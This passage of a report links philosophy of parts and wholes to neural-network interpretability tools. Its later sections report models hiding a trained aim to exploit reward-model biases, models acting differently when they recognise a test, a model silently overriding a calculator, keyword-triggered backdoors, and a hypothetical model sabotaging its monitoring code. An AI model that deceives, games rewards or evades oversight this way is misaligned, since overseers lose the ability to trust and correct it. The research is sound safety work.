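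Figdor makes the opposite objection, that the parts don't have to be simpler. A machine can lift boxes partly because its camshaft lifts valve covers. Nobody thinks this explanation is empty, though lifting appears in it twice, because engineers can explain separately how the camshaft lifts the covers. Figdor argues that the same holds in principle for mental abilities. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, for instance, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, which triggers a choice. Researchers developed the model for people and have since used it to study fruit flies. If it also fitted a group of neurons, they could say that the neurons decide, and then look for the mechanism.

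If Figdor is right, explaining a planner by a smaller planner inside it can still have some value. The explanation is incomplete until someone explains how the smaller planner works, and at some point they have to do this without relying on another planner.

### When a regress is vicious

An infinite regress can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* notes that every natural number has a successor, which has its own successor, and that few people find this worrying. Philosophers call a regress vicious if it gives a reason to reject a theory, and benign if it doesn't.

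Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several reasons. Some theories that produce a regress also contradict themselves, and would be unacceptable anyway. In other cases, we already know that the series can't be endless. The intellectualist legend fails for this second reason, because a person has limited time to think before acting.

Other regresses are merely extravagant. The claim that the Earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on forever, is consistent, and infinite space would have room for all the turtles. Nolan thinks that each extra turtle makes the theory a little worse, so an infinite number is worse still. But David Lewis saw no reason to prefer a theory just because it posits fewer things of the same kind.

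Many disputes about regresses depend on what the series was meant to explain. Suppose Anne has a bag of sugar that she borrowed from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, and so on without end. Each person's sugar has an explanation, but nothing explains why there is any sugar at all. The philosopher Ricki Bliss argues that such a regress is benign if we want to know where each person's bag came from, but vicious if we want to know where the sugar came from in the first place.

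Ross Cameron is less tolerant of endless series. He argued in 2008 that even if each member has its own explanation, a theory with a starting point can be better because it explains all of them together. This gives us some reason to think that the actual world has a starting point, but it doesn't show that every possible world must have one.

The same distinction applies to subagents. A company may want to expand because its directors do, and a director may want to because one of several inner drives outweighed the others. If a theory aims only to explain why a particular agent wants a particular thing, it doesn't matter how many levels of smaller agents there are. But a theory can't explain what it is to want something by saying that every agent's wants come from the wants of smaller agents. The regress is therefore no objection to scale-free theories of agency, which apply one account at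 every level, as theories of how goals combine, but they need something more if they are also meant to explain where agency comes from.

Even then, an endless regress of agents need not be vicious. Following Bob Hale, philosophers distinguish explanations that pass a property along, as the borrowers pass on the sugar, from those that don't. Suppose people do the comparing in the team that finds the largest of eight numbers. Every member is then intelligent, but their intelligence doesn't explain the team's success, because simple machines could take their places. Similarly, an agent's parts might all happen to be agents without their agency explaining the agency of the whole.

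### When do several things make up one thing?

The arguments so far assume that there is a whole with parts. Peter van Inwagen questioned this in *Material Beings* (1990) by asking what must be true of several things for them to compose an object. He called this the special composition question. Things compose an object if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and they leave nothing out.

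One answer is that things always compose a further object, so the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey compose one. Another is that they never do, so only things without parts exist. People who accept the second answer say that where we see a chair, there are many tiny things arranged like a chair, but no further object. Given three things without parts, there are seven objects on the first answer (three single things, three pairs and one trio) and three on the second. Given ten, the totals are 1,023 and ten.

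Most people would prefer to say that some things compose a larger object and others don't, but a good condition for when they do is hard to find. Contact is not enough, because two people who shake hands don't create a new object that vanishes when they let go. Gluing their hands together wouldn't create one either. Van Inwagen argues that things compose something only when their combined activity amounts to a life. On his view, people and cats exist, but chairs don't, and presumably neither do computers.

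Lewis objected to all such conditions. A series of cases that differ only slightly runs from things that clearly compose something to things that clearly don't, so any sharp cut-off would be arbitrary. The boundary can't be vague either, because then it would be vague how many things exist. If two particles were a borderline case of composition, it would be unclear whether there were two objects or three. Lewis thought this count must have a definite answer, and concluded that composition always happens. Van Inwagen, in reply, accepted that it can be vague whether something exists. That is uncomfortable, but so is Lewis's conclusion, which implies that the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey compose an object.

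*Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* makes a similar argument about consciousness, that there is no obvious place to draw a sharp line between matter organised like a brain and matter organised like a table leg. It allows fuzzy lines for properties that reduce to degrees on some underlying scale, and agency may well be such a property. If so, subagents could exist without a sharp boundary between them and other parts, just as mountains exist without a sharp boundary between them and hills.

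Answering the special composition question would do little to help researchers study a network. They need to know which groupings help to explain behaviour, and no answer to the question settles that. If composition always happens, an attention head in one layer and an unrelated neuron in another make up an object, but that object would be useless for explanation. If composition never happens, researchers can still ask which neurons work together.

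### The chariot

The *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about two thousand years old, contains an earlier version of this debate. The monk Nāgasena tells King Milinda that "Nāgasena" is only a name and that no person can be found behind it. When the king objects, Nāgasena asks how he travelled, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the chariot is the axle, the wheels or the pole. The king says it is none of these, nor anything apart from them. In the end he accepts that "chariot" is a name people use when such parts are present, and Nāgasena says the same is true of a person.

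The seventh-century Indian philosopher Candrakīrti considered seven ways in which a chariot might be related to its parts and rejected them all. One was the obvious reply that a chariot is its parts put together in the right way. He also argued that the chariot isn't identical to its parts or separate from them. It doesn't possess them, it isn't in them, and they aren't in it. It isn't the mere collection either, because a heap of the same parts is not a chariot.

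The last possibility is that the chariot is the shape of the parts. Candrakīrti argues that each wheel has the same shape before and after assembly, so the shapes of the individual parts can't distinguish a chariot from its unassembled parts. The shape would have to belong to the collection, but he had already denied that the collection is a real thing that could have a shape.

A modern reader can answer that an arrangement is a relation between the parts and doesn't need to belong to a further object. The arrangement also has a testable effect, since the parts roll as a chariot only when they are assembled. Candrakīrti would agree that chariots carry people. He denies only that a chariot has an existence of its own, which analysis could find independently of its parts and of how people talk and think.

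Ryle has a similar example but draws a less radical conclusion. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. He has made a category mistake, because the university is the way everything he has seen is organised, not another building. Ryle doesn't conclude that there is no university. Someone who examined every neuron in a network and then asked to see the agent might be making the same mistake.

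### Is there a fundamental level?

Many earlier Buddhist philosophers thought that "chariot" and "person" were only convenient names, but that the smallest elements of the world were ultimately real. Candrakīrti disagreed and applied the argument to the parts as well. He held that a wheel cannot be found among its spokes and rim, just as a chariot cannot be found among its wheels and axle.

In *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003), Jonathan Schaffer questioned the assumption on different grounds. Physicists found that atoms contain nuclei and electrons, then that nuclei contain protons and neutrons, and then that these contain quarks. Current theory treats quarks and electrons as having no parts, but atoms were once thought to have none either. Schaffer argued that we have no good evidence that the series ends. If there might be no bottom level, we shouldn't treat people and chairs as less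 real just because they aren't at it.

One reply goes back to Leibniz, who argued that if every object got its reality from its parts, and those parts from theirs, and so on without end, nothing would be real. Schaffer himself argued in 2010 that something must be fundamental, but he held that it is the whole cosmos. On this view, the parts of the world depend on the whole, so it doesn't matter if they can be divided forever. Bliss would reply to Leibniz that each thing in the endless series is as real as any other, because the thing it depends on is always there.

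Whether there is a unique set of parts also depends partly on whether division ends. Suppose one person cuts a six-link chain into halves and another cuts it into thirds. Their pieces are all different, but if each person then divides them as finely as possible, both end up with the same six links. If the chain could be divided forever, it would have no finest division, and they might never arrive at the same pieces. Even when a finest division exists, it doesn't determine whether halves or thirds describe the chain better.

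### Do higher levels do any work?

Jaegwon Kim raised a problem that applies even if everyone agrees on the levels. Suppose a person's decision to open a door depends on a state of their brain.

1. The decision is not the same thing as the brain state.
2. The brain state is enough to make the arm move.
3. The movement doesn't have two separate causes that would each have been enough, like a target hit by two bullets at once.
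4. So the decision doesn't make the arm move.

This is the causal exclusion argument. If it worked for decisions, it would seem to work for anything that depends on a lower level. Ned Block pointed out that if there is no lowest level, every level would then lose its causal power to the one below, and nothing would cause anything. Kim replied that the argument concerns two properties of the same object, one of which depends on the other, and not large and small objects. A table that weighs ten kilograms can push a scale to ten, which none of its particles can do.

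Stephen Yablo gave a more direct reply in 1992, with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson card too, so the card's being red better explains what made the difference.

The same can happen inside a network. Suppose a unit switches on when the sum of two activations exceeds 2.5, and on some input the activations are 1 and 2. Swapping them changes both but leaves the unit on, whereas lowering the 2 to 1 changes only one and switches the unit off. An investigator who reports only that the sum was 3 therefore omits nothing relevant to whether the unit is on.

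Kim could accept this and say that the sum is nothing over and above the two activations. That is a good answer for a network, because a feature is usually a weighted mix of activations too, so it doesn't compete with them to cause the output. The exclusion argument is a bigger problem for someone who thinks a network's goals or beliefs are something beyond its activations and weights. It gives no reason to think that an explanation has to mention every activation.

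### Ascribing to a part what is true of the whole

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused many scientists of what they called the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to say that a part does what only the whole does, such as saying that legs go for a walk because a person uses them to walk. These scientists write that the brain believes, decides or interprets, but Bennett and Hacker argue that only a whole person or animal does these things.

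They are making a claim about meaning. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they think we learn what "believe" means from how people behave and what they say, and a brain doesn't behave in those ways. They conclude that saying a brain believes something is meaningless rather than false, so no experiment could show that it does.

As Figdor reports, Dennett replied that words like "belief" change their meaning when scientists apply them to parts. On his view, a part of the brain has only a weak relative of belief, and its own parts have something weaker still. This fits the idea of homunculi that get steadily less clever. Figdor thinks this reply concedes too much. Physicists have equations that define rotation at any size, so nobody says that only ballerinas really rotate and that planets do something weaker. If a mathematical model of a mental ability fits a part of the brain, scientists have the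 same sort of reason to say that the part has the ability.

On both replies, a researcher who says that a module "wants" something should be able to say which ordinary consequences of wanting still hold, such as choosing different means when the usual ones fail. If none do, "wants" adds nothing to a description of what makes the module active. The charge is strongest against talk of features that know or lie, because a single direction in the activations can do very little that resembles knowing or lying. It is weaker against such talk about the worker programs in an engineered agent, since each of these can hold a conversation and use tools.

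People can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. An auditor would make this mistake by calling the earlier model honest because neither of its personas, Alice and Bob, lies.

### Where the series ends in a trained network

For a trained network, several of these questions have easy answers. The computation divides into additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, and no further. The chips that carry out these operations have parts of their own, but different chips can run the same network and give the same output, apart from rounding. None of the operations needs any intelligence. The ReLU matches the last worker in Dennett's account almost exactly, because it compares its input with zero and passes on the larger. Artificial neurons also fit that account better than living ones do because, as Dennett notes, a computer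 supplies power to all its circuits, so none of them has to compete to survive.

If a network contains subagents, and these contain smaller ones, the series must stop somewhere above the level of the network's arithmetic. The regress is therefore harmless here, because the explanation does not have to rest on an unexplained inner planner.

However, the level at which the series ends doesn't necessarily explain behaviour. The operations come close to meeting all five conditions set out at the start of this report. Anyone who reads the program finds the same ones, they leave nothing out, and they don't split into smaller steps of the same calculation. Changing one has exactly the effect you would calculate by redoing the arithmetic. Further training changes the numbers but not the operations performed on them. Yet even the 67-million-parameter model that researchers decomposed with VPD needs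 on the order of a hundred million operations for each token. The list would also look much the same for an honest model as for a deceptive one of the same design, because the two differ in their weights and in what those weights do together.

So the five conditions can't be sufficient. A good set of parts must also group the operations in a way that shows why the model did one thing and not another. The bottom level doesn't determine those groups, just as the six links don't determine whether to divide the chain into halves or thirds. Near-decomposability would help where it exists, because it gives a reason to draw boundaries where interactions are weak.

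One can also start with what the agent can do and divide its abilities into simpler ones. Gessell and De Brigard warn that in the brain, the result may never match a description built up from the parts. A psychologist might divide memory into encoding and retrieval, while a neuroscientist finds a group of cells that predicts a property missing from the psychologist's account. Gessell and De Brigard raise this as a possibility and do not claim to have shown that it happens.

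Language models may already provide examples. The "John" neuron described earlier responds to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. A top-down decomposition might separate the model's knowledge of computer security from its knowledge of the Bible, but this neuron would not fit within either part. Working from the bottom up, a researcher could describe the neuron correctly and still not find either body of knowledge as a separate part.

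## Explaining behaviour without a single fixed set of parts

Biologists also rarely look for one list of parts that serves every purpose. They divide the heart into chambers and valves to explain how it pumps blood, but to explain why it beats about once a second, they look at the small patch of cells that sets the rhythm and the fibres that carry the signal. Philosophers of science have tried to say what makes a choice of parts good when the choice depends on the question.

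### Parts of a behaviour

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson wrote that scientists usually begin by dividing an activity into simpler operations (decomposition) and then looking for the physical part that performs each one (localisation). Either step can fail. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, "zymase". Biochemists later found that fermentation involves about a dozen reactions, most of which need their own enzyme. The term "zymase" named the ability to ferment sugar without dividing it into operations, and labelling a latent "deception" may do the same for the ability to deceive.

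Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test, mutual manipulability, for whether part of a system is a component of a behaviour. Changing the part has to change the behaviour, and engaging the behaviour has to change the part. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model does sums and tries three units:

| Unit | Does changing it change the sums? | Does giving the model sums change it? |
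|---|---|---|
| Holds a running total | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs 5 on every input | Yes | No |
| Detects digits, but nothing later reads it | No | Yes |

Only the running total passes both tests. Ablation alone would also have picked out the constant, which the model may depend on for everything it does, and a search for units that respond to sums would have included the digit detector.

Some philosophers object that nobody can change what a whole system does without changing some of its parts, so the second half of the test isn't an ordinary case of cause and effect. In 2021 Craver and two co-authors suggested that a component is something on the causal path between the input that starts a behaviour and the behaviour's result. This is easy to check in a network, where an experimenter can set the input, record a unit's activity and then alter it.

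The result depends on which behaviour the researcher picks, but not on the researcher's choices after that. The test therefore rules out parts that aren't involved in producing the behaviour, but more than one set of coordinates can pass. In the earlier example, neurons A and B pass, and so do the rotated parts P and Q, because the input affects all four and changing any of them changes the output.

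### Patterns that compress and predict

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) sets a different standard, by which data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. To find out where a glider on a 200 × 200 grid will be after 400 steps, someone could update all 40,000 cells 400 times, which takes 16 million updates, or just move the glider 100 cells along the diagonal. Gliders aren't part of the game's rule, but the shortcut works until the glider hits something.

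A description doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a model answers some of 1,000 requests and refuses the rest, so that a full list of its decisions takes 1,000 bits. An investigator could instead write a rule and list the exceptions, at about 10 bits each:

| Rule | Length of the rule | Exceptions | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and fairly accurate | 100 bits | 30 | 400 bits |
| Longer and more accurate | 300 bits | 10 | 400 bits |
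| Short and inaccurate | 100 bits | 100 | 1,100 bits |

The last rule is longer than the full list, so it has not captured a pattern. The first two do equally well, and Dennett thought there may be no further fact in such cases about which is right. The choice can then depend on whether the investigator cares more about brevity or accuracy. Either rule still has to work on new requests, because a rule can fit old ones by luck.

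Occasionally a short description of a network is exactly right. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a small network that plays the game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training, and left about 96% of them at zero. Two AI models translated the weights into Python programs without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks. A network trained on the same kind of game uses nearly all its weights, so we shouldn't expect it to compress this well.

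### Several decompositions of one network

Williams and colleagues apply the philosophy of mechanisms to neural networks. Mechanisms can be nested, so a neuron firing can count as a simple step at one level and have its own mechanism of ion channels at the level below, and neither level is more real. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different aims to need different decompositions. Different aims don't explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds differ, because the aim stays the same.

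Williams and colleagues also think behaviour can reveal more about mechanisms than interpretability researchers usually assume. For instance, a model that adds numbers column by column should make more mistakes when it has to carry, while one that recalls memorised sums should make more mistakes on rare sums. Researchers can check for these patterns first, and then know what kind of part to look for inside the network.

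### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now picks specific problems in making advanced AI safe and measures its progress on proxy tasks, tests that researchers can run today and that track a longer-term aim.

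Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a large part of the reason. The team spent most of 2024 on them, at first mainly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before a dictionary became useful. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier based on a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs also did poorly at making models unlearn things. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations a researcher hadn't thought of, but do worse than simpler methods, such as steering vectors and linear probes, when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

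The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. This gave them a single direction, which they could use without a list of the model's other parts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

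The team doesn't rule out that full reverse engineering would work with more time. Richard Ngo, commenting on the announcement, objected that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related complaint that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that need fewer resources on a benchmark, the research that survives will be whatever does well on the benchmark, whether or not it produces understanding. The SAE results show how this could happen, because a method tested only on finding known concepts gets no credit for producing an unexpected hypothesis.

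### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic has used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. It works like an SAE but replaces the latents with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads the activations at one token and describes them in words. The reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activations. They trained the pair as follows:

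1. Record the model's activations at the end of many text snippets, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each snippet.
2. Train the verbalizer to write the summary from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summary.
3. Give the verbalizer new activations, and let the reconstructor rebuild them from its descriptions.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.
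5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **h** is the real list of activations, **ĥ** is its reconstruction and **h̄** is the average over all texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Step 2 alone typically gave 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

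This score doesn't measure whether descriptions are true or even readable. In some early runs that skipped the summaries, the text became garbled as the score rose. The finished versions don't seem to rely on a hidden code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

The descriptions also have some causal relevance. Claude Opus 4.6 usually rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits before the model had written the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to "mouse" and its related words. They rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd.

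### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

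In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden aim. The model's developers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score responses during training). They had then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

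With a natural language autoencoder, agents could do this without seeing any training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they showed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder didn't help agents find significantly more of the biases, and its advantage disappeared when agents could search just the pretraining texts, where the fictional study was easy to find.

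The researchers used the same method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked the descriptions. Signs of suspicion appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. For comparison, they appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

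### Invented details

The verbalizer's output often includes made-up details, and these didn't become rarer during training. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it mentioned a famous source that wasn't in the text. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true.

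Researchers can check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the model suspects or plans. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false. If the text is a recipe, a description that mentions dogs is unlikely to be right, but the network might conceivably be representing something about dogs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. In one audit, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then confirmed this by tracing how SAE features influenced the output. Although SAEs are unstable, the researchers found them useful here because they only needed to check one claim about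 one response.

The method also explains less than its readable output might lead a reader to think. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* points out that the method describes a layer's activations, but not the computation that turns them into a later layer's activations. The paper proposes a similar tool for describing the difference between the two sets of activations.

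### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number in a calculation would change if each earlier number rose slightly. Anthropic averages Jacobians over many positions in many texts to get one linear map for each layer. The map turns that layer's activations into a list of relevant tokens rather than sentences.

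A few bad positions can distort the lens's average. If slightly raising an activation would raise the score for "Paris" at rates of 0.8 and 0.6 at two positions, the average is 0.7. A third, very noisy position with a rate of −5 would bring the average down to −1.2, and the lens would then count the activation against "Paris". An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

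Goworek and colleagues note that the lens can produce more text about a model's inner workings than the model outputs, and they suggest that AI agents could read much of it.

### Repairing a model by editing its weights

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes the repair and repeats the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. When the Qwen model reasoned about mathematics problems, it usually repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra could test edits on practice problems but couldn't use ordinary training. It traced the loops to one direction that two layers wrote into the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9%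 to 48.1%.

Claude Opus 5.5 fixed the same fault differently. Its best edit changed 6,144 weights near the output, which made the model's choice of words more random, "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. The score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%, and the extra randomness accounted for only about 28% of that gain. In one run, Opus considered removing a loop direction but rejected the idea because the activations that distinguished looping answers also reflected ordinary reasoning and the difficulty of the problem.

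A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the edited part caused the fault, just as a driver can stop a car with a stuck accelerator by pressing the brake. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that a score-raising edit may come from search rather than understanding. Opus used 20 rounds of practice problems to find its best edit, so trial and error probably played some part.

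This fault was also unusually easy to fix. In Kundu's tests, every answer that the unedited model finished was correct, so an edit mainly had to make it stop. Neither Astra nor Opus could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested AI agents on 42 tasks and found that they couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. This is compatible with Kundu's result if removing an obstacle is much easier than adding an ability.

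### Ruling out a mechanism nobody has seen

The main objection to all this work is that explaining one behaviour at a time may miss a mechanism that hasn't yet done anything. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for.

The objection matters fairly little for predicting behaviour in familiar situations. An overlooked mechanism that affects such behaviour will cause wrong predictions, which an investigator can count. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of seeing none. That could still mean about 1,000 failures in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble the tested ones, so the objection applies in full to new situations.

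Repairing a fault requires even less, because the developer only has to find something that changes it, then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. Opus's best edit only partly fixed the fault. Repetitive loops fell from about 90% of answers to 7%, but a third of answers still ran out of tokens, now mostly because of long reasoning that didn't repeat. A mechanism that the developer missed could also cause side effects that the tests don't cover. Developers can usually find and correct these later, unless the first failure is a catastrophe.

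The objection is strongest when someone wants assurance that a model will never do a certain thing. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. No number of tests without the keyword would reveal this. They gave Astra the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one, without letting it run any code. Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoning had happened throughout training, but in 7 of 10 when it had happened afterwards. It never found the keyword or worked out what the keyword did. When one of two small add-ons to a model contained a backdoor, Astra picked the right one in 30 of 64 attempts, which is no better than guessing. A real auditor would have a harder task, because nobody would have told them that one of the models was poisoned.

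Reading activations could do better, since they may reveal a model's hidden knowledge even on ordinary prompts. In the audited version of Haiku, the autoencoder's output sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" This depended on the layer, as the output of autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Autoencoders also leave 20–40% of the variation in activations unexplained, so if their output doesn't mention a dangerous plan, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

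Nanda replies that proving the absence of deception is too narrow an aim for the field. If a model puts a security hole in its own monitoring code, for example, developers will need to know whether it was confused or acting deliberately, and interpretability can help them find out without a complete list of parts. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he adds that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want. His argument is a good reason to do the more modest work, but he concedes the objection about assurance.

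Defenders can also point out that even a complete list of parts wouldn't provide assurance by itself, because an auditor could miss a dangerous combination of parts, as in Nanda's example of the neurons for socks and pointed objects. A complete list would still help, because an auditor can't check a combination that includes a part missing from the list.

Restricting an agent's access can rule out some behaviour without any analysis of the model's parts. An agent without access to a payment system can't send money, as long as the restriction holds. But many agents need such access to be useful, and the restriction doesn't show what the model would do with it.
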